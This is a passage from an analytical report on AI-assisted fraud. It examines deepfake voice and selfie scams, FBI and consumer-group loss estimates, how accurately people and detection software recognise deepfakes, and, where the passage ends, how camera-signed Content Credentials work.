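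Even when an imitated voice convinces the victim, fraudsters may not be able to move all the money out of reach in time. This happened at Fideuram and again in a 2025 fraud that used an AI-generated voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto. The fraudsters asked wealthy business owners for money to free journalists who had supposedly been kidnapped, and the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that investigators found nearly a million euros in two suspects' Dutch bank accounts, and Moratti got his money back.

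Deepfakes could ease this shortage. Fraudsters who get an altered selfie past a bank's check can open an account and use it for telephone scams that involve no AI. The ABN AMRO case, which involved small sums and a clumsy mistake, is therefore probably a better guide to mass fraud than the loss at Fideuram.

Criminals can already get accounts by paying real customers for theirs or tricking them into handing them over, so a fake applicant is only worth using if it is cheaper or safer than a willing accomplice. Opening many accounts also gives a bank more applications to compare. One selfie of a man, sent with a woman's passport, led ABN AMRO to dozens of other accounts. A gang with better software might avoid that mistake, but it would still have to avoid repeating a face, a phone or a pattern of payments across hundreds of applications.

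## How much fraud and identity theft involves AI?

About 2 per cent of the internet-crime complaints that the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, and these complaints accounted for about 4 per cent of the reported losses. Very few of the complaints that mentioned AI concerned identity theft. The true shares could be much higher or somewhat lower, because the FBI counts what victims write in their complaints, and victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used AI.

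### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It also counted the complaints related to AI for the first time and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

share of complaints = 22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2%

share of losses = $893 million ÷ $20,877 million = 4.3%

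mean loss = $893 million ÷ 22,364 = about $39,900

The mean loss across all complaints was about $20,700, roughly half the mean for AI-related complaints. Most of the difference is due to the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. Investment fraud, where losses are large whatever tools the fraudster uses, accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71 per cent.

| | AI-related complaints | All complaints |
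|---|---|---|
| Share that concern investment fraud | 19% | 7% |
| Mean loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Mean loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |
| Mean loss overall | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The mean loss in AI-related complaints was 22 per cent higher than usual within investment fraud and 11 per cent higher outside it. Even these smaller gaps may not be due to AI. Someone who spends months talking to a fraudster tends to lose more and has more time to notice that the messages or videos look artificial.

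AI came up much more often in some kinds of fraud than in others:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and false relatives | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Identity theft | 460 | 1.5% | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
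| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send a payment. AI-related losses in this category were $30 million, only slightly more than Arup lost in one fraud, so a single large case could change the total considerably. The breakdown by type also omits 8,868 of the AI-related complaints, with losses of about $95 million.

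### What counts as AI-related

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related when its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That covers romance fraud messages written by a chatbot, cloned voices and fake celebrity videos. Read literally, it also covers a complaint from someone who paid for an "AI trading program" that never existed, even if nobody used AI to deceive them. This could matter a good deal, because investment fraud dominates the losses.

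There is no separate total for deepfakes. The nearest figure is for "distress" scams, in which fraudsters use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims claimed losses of just over $5 million from these, less than 1 per cent of the AI-related total.

The identity-theft figure is smaller still. The 460 complaints had a mean loss of about $3,600, compared with $5,900 for all identity-theft complaints. Some cases were probably counted under other types, because the FBI gives each complaint only one type, and a stolen password might count as phishing or as a personal data breach. But even if every AI-related complaint in those two categories was identity theft, the total would be 2,467 complaints and $31 million, or 3.4 per cent of the AI-related losses.

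These complaints are a particularly poor guide to deepfakes used against banks. A tenant whose passport copy was used to open an account at ABN AMRO might discover the account, but he would never have seen the fraudster's altered selfie, so he would have no reason to mention AI. When the identity is synthetic, there may be nobody to file a complaint.

### Victims who miss AI and victims who assume it

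The number of complaints that really involved AI depends on two shares that nobody has measured:

complaints that involved AI = complaints that mention AI × p ÷ r

Here p is the share of mentions of AI that are correct, and r is the share of victims of AI-assisted crime who mention AI when they complain. If both are 50 per cent, the errors cancel out and the FBI's count of AI-related complaints is right. If 80 per cent of mentions are correct but only one victim in ten mentions AI, the true number is eight times as high, about 179,000, or 18 per cent of all complaints. If every victim mentions AI but half of the mentions are mistaken, the true number is about 11,000.

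It seems likely that more cases of AI fraud are missed than are wrongly attributed to AI. Victims have little to notice when a fraudster polishes an email with a language model, and they mistake a successful voice clone for the real person. But news stories about deepfakes may encourage people to blame AI when the caller was a good mimic, as may have happened in the Fideuram case.

The FBI also believes that its count is too low. It points out that all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion, and concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

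People over 60 filed 20 per cent of all complaints but only 14 per cent of those related to AI. They may encounter AI less often, or they may be less likely to recognise it, in which case the count would understate their share of AI-related cases.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has tried to correct the FBI's figures for crimes that victims never report. In the July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), it puts the true cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The method is a single multiplication. A government survey found that 14 per cent of fraud victims had told the police, so the federation multiplies every reported loss by about 7.1 (1 ÷ 0.14):

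$893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion

It applies the same factor to ransomware, romance fraud and the losses of every American state. The factor comes from *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report based on interviews with about 51,200 adults. The factor fits AI-related losses badly for several reasons.

The 14 per cent is a share of victims, but the federation uses it to scale up a sum of money. People who lose more are more likely to go to the police. In Morgan's survey, victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who did not. Losses reported to the police therefore made up $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total, or 45 per cent. Using that share instead would give a multiplier of about 2.2, which would turn $893 million into $2.0 billion.

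The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges this problem in its original report of March 2026, but defends the 14 per cent by arguing that no established national estimate reliably measures the difference. Morgan's figures for money lost are imprecise, because a few large losses can change them a lot, but they come from the same survey as the 14 per cent, and the report should at least have mentioned them.

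The survey also covered different crimes, excluding frauds against businesses and measuring identity theft separately. It found too few victims of investment fraud for Morgan to give a reporting rate, yet investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. For the other types of fraud, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 9 per cent for fake charities to 37 per cent for people posing as relatives or romantic partners.

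Another weakness works in the opposite direction, because telling the police is not the same as filing a complaint on the FBI's website. Morgan's survey grouped that website with the FTC and several other federal agencies, and only 10 per cent of victims had contacted any of them. The share who used the FBI's website must have been lower, so estimating the number of victims would require a larger factor.

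The result therefore varies widely with the reporting rate one chooses:

| Assumed reporting rate | Factor | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (share of money lost, Morgan's survey) | 2.2 | $2.0 billion |
| 26% (share of victims, a 2025 Pew poll on online scams) | 3.8 | $3.4 billion |
| 14% (share of victims, Morgan's survey) | 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| 4–5% (lowest rates the federation cites) | 20–25 | $18–22 billion |

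The federation calls its overall estimate a floor, but the first two rows are lower, and both use data that the federation cites. None of the rows gives a reliable figure for AI, because a factor for unreported crime does not change p or r. The factor adds victims who did not report the crime, but it does not account for those who reported it without realising that AI was involved, or who wrongly blamed AI. It also assumes that victims of AI-assisted fraud are as likely to report it as other victims.

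Publicity then made the figure more misleading. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), a press release from the Consumer Federation of America, says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the losses. The $148 billion already includes that sum, because the FBI applies the label "AI-related" to complaints it has already counted as investment fraud, extortion and so on.

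Estimates for fraud as a whole, with or without AI, are just as uncertain. The FTC told Congress in 2026 that fraud might have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported cases. In 2025, the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, recommended that agencies develop a common definition of scams and a government-wide estimate. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

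### Did identity theft rise as deepfakes became cheap?

If deepfakes were causing identity theft on a large scale, the official totals might be expected to rise as the tools became cheaper. American totals have risen. According to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, which summarises FTC data, the agency received 1,358,253 reports of identity theft in 2025, about 20 per cent more than the 1,135,265 of the year before. The FBI's much smaller series rose faster:

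| FBI identity-theft complaints | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 19,778 | 21,403 | 31,675 |
| Losses | $126 million | $174 million | $186 million |
| Mean loss | $6,400 | $8,100 | $5,900 |

Complaints to the FBI rose by 48 per cent in 2025, but losses rose by only 7 per cent. Victims' accounts suggest that AI explains little of the increase in complaints, since only 460 complaints mention it, equal to less than a twentieth of the increase of 10,272. Many other categories also grew quickly, with complaints about threats of violence more than tripling, so part of the rise may reflect changes in who complains or how the FBI sorts complaints.

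Credit card fraud accounted for two-thirds of the overall increase in the FTC's figures. Reports of criminals misusing existing cards or opening new ones rose from 449,094 to 597,770. A criminal can often commit this kind of fraud with a card number or a Social Security number, without imitating the victim's face or voice. Some card issuers do ask applicants for a selfie, so criminals could have used deepfakes in some cases, but the figures contain no evidence of this.

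The FTC's database of reports also gained 70 new data sources in 2025, according to the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), so some of the growth may come from wider collection. The FBI's complaint centre contributes to the database, so the FTC and FBI series are not fully independent evidence of the same trend.

Most identity theft never reaches these databases. The University of Illinois' *4 Steps to Guard Against Identity Theft* cites a Bureau of Justice Statistics estimate that 23.9 million Americans, about 9 per cent of people aged 16 and over, were victims in 2021. If that number stayed the same every year, the FTC's reports would equal 4.7 per cent of victims in 2024 and 5.7 per cent in 2025. An increase of one percentage point in the share of victims who report would therefore produce the entire 20 per cent rise in reports, even with no increase in crime.

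The 2021 estimate shows that identity theft was already a mass crime before the large growth in shared image models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Criminals did not need convincing fake faces to reach tens of millions of people, and the older methods still work. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit that helps victims, reports in *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) that a data breach, a stolen phone or a successful scam can each lead to misuse of several accounts at different institutions.

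None of these requires a deepfake, although one could make the scam more persuasive or help the stolen identity pass a bank's checks afterwards. In the centre's data, 158 of the people with more than one incident had suffered both the takeover of an existing account and the opening of a new one. A victim may report each incident separately to a bank or an agency, so the number of reports can grow faster than the number of victims.

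### Growth rates from companies that sell identity checks

Companies that sell identity checks see evidence that victims do not, such as the selfies and videos that applicants submit. Their figures could fill an important gap, but a growth rate alone doesn't show how common deepfakes are. Suppose a company checks 10 million applications a year and finds 100 deepfakes in the first year and 1,000 in the second. It can truthfully report a 900 per cent rise, even though it found deepfakes in only one in 10,000 applications in the second year.

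The rise might not reflect more fraud. The company may have improved its detector, or taken on a cryptocurrency exchange that attracts more criminals than its other clients do. One gang that submits the same fake face 500 times could account for half of the second year's total. And if the company blocked every attempt, no bank or customer lost anything. The growth rate reflects only attempts the company detected among its own clients. Estimating how common such attempts are also requires the number of applications it checked, and a growth rate published without that number is nearly useless for this purpose.

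### Is mass identity theft by deepfake happening?

Deepfakes are plausibly used to steal large numbers of identities, but no official figures show this. Identity theft is a mass crime, and people reported losing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 to frauds that they connected with AI. However, most of that money went to investment fraud, in which victims generally sent the money themselves. The evidence for large-scale identity theft using deepfakes comes from cases such as the one at ABN AMRO, which prove that the method can work dozens of times at one bank.

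The low official count is only weak evidence that deepfakes are rarely used to open accounts in other people's names, because the FBI relies on reports from victims, while any deepfake would be in the bank's files. A bank could answer much of the question itself by randomly choosing 1,000 accounts that it knows criminals opened this way and having specialists examine the stored selfies and videos. If 100 accounts had altered or generated faces, deepfakes would have helped open roughly 8 to 12 per cent of such accounts at that bank. This would be a minimum, because the examiners would miss some good fakes, but it would not depend on whether victims had guessed that AI was involved.

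## How well can people and software recognise a deepfake?

People do little better than guessing when judging whether a picture of a face is real. They do somewhat better with voices, and sometimes with moving faces. Good software is much more accurate than people on fakes like those in its training data, but it makes many more mistakes on fakes from unfamiliar generators and on compressed files. Specialists searching a bank's stored selfies for deepfakes would have the same difficulties.

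### People looking at faces

In most experiments about half the items are fake, so someone who guesses is right about 50 per cent of the time. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants:

| Type of material | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
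| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |
| All | 56% | 49–62% |

Every interval includes 50 per cent, so people may have been guessing. The intervals are also wide enough to allow for moderate skill, especially with audio, which had only eight results.

A more precise answer comes from a later analysis of still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026). It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1 per cent, reliably above chance. That is too low to be useful to a bank, because someone with that accuracy misjudges about 44 faces in every 100. Participants were also right less often about fake faces than about real ones, and catching fraudsters depends on recognising the fakes.

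Training helps a little. In the experiments Diel's team reviewed, accuracy rose to 65 per cent when people received feedback, help from software or fakes with exaggerated faults, and to 62 per cent in the comparable experiments on still faces. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, found that such efforts had mixed results and that accuracy varied widely with the quality of the fake and with whether participants knew the person shown.

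Movement helps people recognise deepfakes. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, asked 2,203 students to rate 200 faces each, half of them generated, and ran a second study with videos. According to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026), participants performed at chance on the still faces but judged about two-thirds of the videos correctly. Software was up to 97 per cent accurate on the pictures but performed at chance on the videos.

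The contrast is less general than it looks. The still pictures came from an older generator, and the researchers had removed fakes with visible faults. Removing these made the task harder for people but not necessarily for software. Other detectors do much better than chance on video.

### People listening to voices

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far, an online game in which players heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements, and the fakes came from 138 voice systems. An earlier version ran in 2021 with 13 systems.

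| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that listeners recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine recordings that listeners recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Accuracy of the researchers' software | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the faults in fake speech as well as before but have grown suspicious of real speech. I would say the listeners had also become worse at telling the two apart. Their false alarm rate, the share of real recordings they called fake, rose from 27 to 36 per cent, while their detection rate stayed about the same. Greater suspicion alone would have raised both rates. Some of the change may also come from the material, since the later game drew its genuine clips from three different collections.

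Listeners recognised only 61 per cent of the fakes from commercial voice services, which fraudsters can easily use. The game played difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which made it somewhat harder than a random selection. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices, though the results make neither listeners nor the industry look good.

A father who gets a scam call in his daughter's voice wants to know whether it is her, and may never consider whether the voice is artificial. In an experiment reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both voices belonged to the same person. The median listener said they did for 83 per cent of pairs containing a real voice and its clone. The figure was 11 per cent for pairs of different but similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering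 "same" every time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that participants were right about 60 per cent of the time when asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated.

Knowing the speaker may help less than one would hope. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which students heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37 per cent of cases. However, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people remember the voices of partners and close friends in much more detail, so these voices may be harder to imitate. Its experiments used only unfamiliar voices and did not test this.

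Listeners also do badly with simulated scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 participants classified only 37.5 per cent of them correctly, although such a small sample is weak evidence that people do worse than chance.

### What detectors look for

Many detectors look for traces left by the generator. A generator builds fine detail from a much smaller set of numbers, which can leave regular patterns too faint to see. Face swaps can also leave a seam where the new face meets the old picture. A network trained on many real and fake pictures learns to recognise such traces, but it may learn those specific to certain generators rather than any common to all fakes.

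A second approach looks for inconsistencies over time. A face may look right in each frame while its shape or lighting shifts slightly from one to the next. In *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling*, Benhama, Allili and Hamadene (2026) follow one face through 20 successive frames and take 68 measurements in each, including skin colour, texture, the distance between the eyes and signs of repeated compression. A second network then looks for inconsistent changes. Other detectors check blinking, head movements, whether the lips match the sound, or the slight changes in skin colour caused by the pulse. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite accuracies from 50 to 96 per cent for methods based on such features, and note that the methods need high-quality footage.

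Detectors can also compare a video with known footage of the person it supposedly shows. People have characteristic ways of moving their head and mouth when they speak, and a face swap may reproduce the face while keeping the fraudster's movements. This method needs genuine footage of the person speaking, which is available for a chief executive with hours of public speeches. It doesn't work for a new bank customer, for whom the bank has only a passport photo, or for a synthetic identity, which has no genuine footage.

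Most of the strongest recent detectors start from a large model already trained on ordinary pictures, videos or recordings. The model turns each file into a vector. Developers then train a classifier to recognise which vectors come from fakes, and may also adjust part of the large model. Starting from a large model usually works better than training a detector from scratch, because the model already captures many of the patterns in ordinary material.

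Some detectors combine several such models. *LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses three to judge the whole picture and two to judge small patches, then averages their results. For the patches, it counts only the most suspicious tenth, because averaging all of them can hide signs of forgery in a few. If ten of a picture's 100 patches score 0.9 for signs of forgery and the rest score 0.1, the overall average is 0.18, which looks harmless, but the average of the top tenth is 0.9. LOGER came second in a 2026 competition for detecting fakes in degraded pictures.

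### How to read an AUC

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, the chance that a random fake scores above a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every fake scores above every genuine item.

Suppose a detector gives three fakes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine pictures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a fake with a genuine picture. The fake has the higher score in eight of them, and the only exception is the fake at 0.4 against the genuine picture at 0.6:

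AUC = 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89

A bank cannot use an AUC to decide about an applicant, because it has to choose a threshold score above which it will flag a picture. If this bank sets the threshold at 0.65, it catches two of the three fakes with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also wrongly flags one genuine customer in three. The AUC is the same in both cases, so the bank also needs to know the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the threshold it would use.

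### Familiar and unfamiliar fakes

Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on deepfakes that people had shared online during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) summarises the results. The AUC of the best open-source detectors was 45 to 50 per cent lower than on academic tests. The strongest off-the-shelf one scored 0.56 on images, close to guessing, and 0.63 on video. Commercial detectors did better, with a best AUC of 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy.

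Detectors have improved since, although the gap remains. Collins, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, tested six earlier detectors and their own, preparing the videos in the same way for all of them. The familiar fakes came from the four methods in a standard training set. The unfamiliar ones came from 17 other datasets published between 2018 and 2025. The table gives the AUCs of four of the detectors:

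| Detector | Familiar fakes | Unfamiliar fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 0.955 | 0.872 |
| Effort | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| GenD, the strongest earlier detector | 0.987 | 0.916 |
| The researchers' new detector | 0.994 | 0.928 |

The new detector scored 0.994 on familiar fakes and 0.928 on unfamiliar ones, which means it rated a genuine video as more likely to be fake than an actual fake in 0.6 per cent of familiar pairs and 7.2 per cent of unfamiliar ones, about twelve times as often. The detector that did best on familiar fakes also did best on unfamiliar ones, so familiar scores are of some use for comparing detectors, but they greatly overstate how well detectors perform on unfamiliar fakes.

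In *VIGIL*, Li, Xu and Chen (2026) tested different kinds of unfamiliarity separately. Their detector uses a language model that can read images. The model first chooses which parts of the face to inspect, then receives measurements of their fine detail and uses these to reach a verdict. They trained the detector on 20,000 real pictures and 20,000 fakes from only three generators, then tested it at five levels of difficulty. The table compares it with DDA, the best of eight specialised detectors they trained on the same material, and with Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro.

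| Test pictures | VIGIL | DDA | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The same three generators, new faces | 98.6% | 97.8% | 72.3% |
| 2. Related generators | 96.7% | 94.6% | 85.9% |
| 3. Other kinds of generator, including commercial ones | 95.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% |
| 4. Real pictures with altered faces | 89.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| 5. Pictures from social media and similar sources | 86.0% | 80.7% | 69.9% |

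VIGIL's accuracy fell by only three percentage points on a completely new type of generator. It fell further on real pictures with local changes, where most of the picture contains no trace of a generator, and on pictures from social media, which had also lost quality through compression and resizing. On the hardest of the four sources at level 5, its accuracy was 72.2 per cent.

Level 4 is probably closest to the altered selfies in the ABN AMRO case. A detector that scored 98.6 per cent on wholly generated faces could therefore be less accurate for a bank whose fraudsters start from real photographs.

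The same researchers built VIGIL and the test, so VIGIL might score lower on another team's test. But they had no obvious reason to make their own detector's scores fall so steeply, and DDA shows much the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro does not, because it had no special training on the three generators and so had no advantage on their fakes. Newer general models may do better, but on these results a chatbot is a poor substitute for a specialised detector when checking whether a selfie is real.

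### Does a good score mean that a detector recognises forgery?

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, asked how much of a test someone could solve without a specialised detector. They took large models that had learned from ordinary videos, pictures or speech, and left them unchanged. On top of each they trained a linear probe, one of the simplest possible classifiers:

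score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The z's are the numbers in the large model's vector for a file. The probe learns only a weight w for each number and a constant b, so it cannot learn complicated new cues. If it does nearly as well as a purpose-built detector, then information the general model already had is enough to do nearly as well on the test.

| Test | Simple probe | Best purpose-built detector |
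|---|---|---|
| AI-generated video (AUC) | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Fake faces (AUC) | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| Fake voices (equal error rate, lower is better) | 4.8% | 4.0% |

A detector's equal error rate is its error rate when it is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags.

Pagon and colleagues argue that high scores on these tests are poor evidence of "forensic understanding". The detectors may still be useful, because a general model may record a generator's traces along with everything else, which would give the probe real evidence of forgery. The video probe, trained on fakes from one generator, also recognised many from the other 30. The audit is more damaging to claims that a complicated detector has learned something special, because the tests can barely distinguish it from a simple one.

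The averages also hide large differences between generators. The video probe's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 depending on the generator, and the face probe's from 0.60 to 0.95. In another test with 84 English voice systems, a probe caught 89 per cent of the fakes on average, but only 39 per cent of those from the system that was hardest to detect. A fraudster needs only one generator that evades detection, so the worst result may be more informative than the average.

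The researchers could partly predict which generators would be difficult. For each generator, they calculated

margin = distance from genuine training items − distance from the nearest training fakes

using the vectors from the large models. Fakes with a large margin resembled fakes the probe had already met, and it tended to catch them. Those with a small or negative margin looked more like genuine material. A test can therefore include dozens of new generators and still be fairly easy, if most of them produce fakes similar to the old ones.

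### Retraining a detector continuously

One way to help detectors recognise fakes from unfamiliar generators is to keep adding those generators' output to the training data. Miyachi and Uys describe BitMind Forensics, a detector trained this way. It comes from an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for generating fakes that current detectors miss, and others for submitting better detectors. BitMind then develops the winning designs further.

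Both researchers work for BitMind, which offers the detector to customers online, and they call it "our own product". They nevertheless report some unflattering results. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the version from April 2026 performed as follows:

| | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate | 58% | 24% |
| Accuracy at the normal setting | 86% | 73% |

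At its normal setting, the video detector caught 58 per cent of the fakes but also flagged 14 per cent of the genuine videos. When it was adjusted to flag only 1 per cent of genuine videos, it missed three in four fakes. These error rates are hard to infer from the detector's AUC of 0.822.

These AUCs are slightly higher than those of the best commercial detectors in the original test, but the comparison favours BitMind. A detector trained up to 2026 had two more years of generators to learn from, while the fakes in the test still dated from 2024.

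Comparing versions of the same detector is a better test of retraining. On a fixed set of pictures from recent generators, the AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. For video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The later versions had trained on other fakes from some of these generators, so the results show how much retraining helps once a generator's fakes are available, but not how well the detector handles a new generator.

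Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on fakes that competition participants made more than two months later. It caught 92 per cent of the images and 80 per cent of the videos. This is encouraging because none of those files existed when BitMind trained the detector, but they came from the same competition as much of its training data. The set also included no genuine files, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent, and the test could not measure the false alarm rate.

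Fraudsters can also alter a fake to mislead a detector. BitMind's AUC fell from 0.969 on unaltered pictures to 0.695 on those that researchers had altered most strongly to fool seven other detectors. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, its detection rate fell from 71 to 11 per cent. Retraining on altered pictures might recover some of that loss, but fraudsters could then alter their fakes to mislead the retrained detector.

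### Compression, telephone calls and live video

Files lose detail without anyone trying to hide a forgery. Messaging services compress pictures and websites shrink them, which removes some of the faint patterns that detectors use. Li and colleagues compressed their test pictures and compared the results:

| Detector | Original pictures | Mild compression | Stronger compression |
|---|---|---|---|
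| VIGIL | 93.1% | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| DDA | 88.8% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| C2P-CLIP | 72.2% | 52.8% | 52.0% |

Compression hardly affected the better detectors, but even the mildest compression reduced C2P-CLIP's accuracy almost to chance. A buyer who tested detectors only on original files would miss this difference. Blurring harmed DDA more than compression did. At the strongest level of blurring, DDA's accuracy fell to 77.8 per cent and VIGIL's to 87.4 per cent.

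Telephone calls also remove much of the sound. A traditional line carries 8,000 samples of sound per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz. Pagon and colleagues tested clips of about four seconds with 16,000 samples per second, enough for frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. A traditional call would lose any cue above 4,000 hertz. The researchers also cite a competition in which voice detectors became much less accurate after ordinary audio processing.

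Müller and Choong's software would probably be less accurate on calls to a bank than the 94.5 per cent reported, though by how much is unknown. It was trained on public and internal recordings, which may have included output from some of the voice systems used in the test. A fair test would send genuine and cloned voices through real telephone networks, including poor mobile connections, and use voice systems absent from the detector's training data.

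With live video, the detector also has to decide before the conversation ends. LOGER processes about 17 images per second on a powerful data-centre processor, and Wu and colleagues recommend using it at that speed to examine files afterwards. A video call typically shows 25 or 30 frames per second. A detector does not need to check every frame, and BitMind's uses only about 16 from a whole video. However, a company would need to run the detector on every call it wanted to protect.

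Deepfakes in live video calls may be easier to detect than those made in advance, because the generator has only a fraction of a second to produce each frame and cannot correct its mistakes. But the call's video compression may hide those mistakes. Tests on deepfakes made in advance do not show which effect is larger.

### Testing identity checks

One benchmark comes closer to the pictures that a bank receives. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, supplied a test of face-swapped pictures under different conditions. The fakes came from public photo collections rather than real applications. Miyachi and Uys report these AUCs:

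| Pictures | BitMind | SBI, an older detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| Compressed | 0.855 | 0.747 |
| Reduced in size | 0.799 | 0.361 |

An AUC of 0.361 means that SBI usually rated a genuine picture as more suspicious than a fake one, which is worse than guessing at random. BitMind's newer detector did better, but MAT, which is also older, beat it on both the compressed and the smaller pictures, so the newest detector is not always the best one for a particular kind of file.

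None of these scores measures how well a liveness check works, because the check also has to stop replays of genuine footage. Liveness checks therefore need their own error rates, namely the share of attacks they let through and the share of genuine applicants they reject.

Laboratories need to report the detection rate separately for each kind of attack. Suppose a laboratory makes 950 attempts with printed photographs and 50 with masks, and the check stops every photograph but no masks. Its overall detection rate is 95 per cent, yet any fraudster with a mask would get through. Injection attacks need a separate test, in which the laboratory feeds video directly into the app.

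The number of attempts matters too. If a check stops all 300 attacks of one kind, the true share that would get through could still be about 1 per cent:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A check that let through 1 per cent of attacks would have about a 5 per cent chance of stopping 300 attacks in a row. For a fraudster who can make hundreds of applications cheaply, a 1 per cent success rate might be enough. A certificate that records only that a product passed, without the number and kinds of attacks used in the test, does not give enough information to judge this risk.

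### The best current estimates

Two detectors had similar accuracy on separate collections of images from everyday sources. VIGIL was right 86.0 per cent of the time at its hardest level, and BitMind's detector was right 85.8 per cent of the time on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The estimate for video is less certain because it comes from a single test of 814 clips, run by the company that makes the detector.

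| | People | Software, familiar fakes | Software, harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 53–56% | About 99% | About 86% |
| Video | 57–67% | AUC of about 0.99 | About 73%; AUC of 0.82 |
| Voice | 62–69% | About 95% | About 84–89% of fakes caught |

The voice figures rest on the weakest evidence. The upper end of the last range comes from Pagon and colleagues' probe, which they tested on 84 voice systems without any genuine recordings for comparison. The lower end is the accuracy of Müller and Choong's software on fakes from voice systems that work like language models, which were among the hardest for it to detect. Both tests used clean clips, so neither figure indicates the accuracy a bank could expect on the telephone.

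## What can watermarks and signed media histories prove?

A valid signature on a picture or recording shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A hidden watermark can show that a particular company's generator probably made the file. Neither proves that the scene was real or that the speaker told the truth, and at present the absence of both means very little. Signatures and watermarks are added when someone creates the file, whereas detectors infer its origin from its content. Both methods therefore depend on the makers of cameras and generators to include them, and a fraudster can choose a generator that adds neither.

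### How a camera signs a picture

The main standard for signed provenance is Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains it so that C2PA's intended users, who include publishers and ordinary viewers, can verify where a file came from and what happened to it. Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. The standard calls these assertions.
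2. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a string of typically 256 bits. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.
3. The camera collects the hashes of the picture and the assertions in a claim, then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera.
4. The camera packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and stores it in the file.
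5. When a picture editor crops the photograph, the editing program adds its own manifest, which records the crop, refers to the camera's manifest and contains a new hash and signature.

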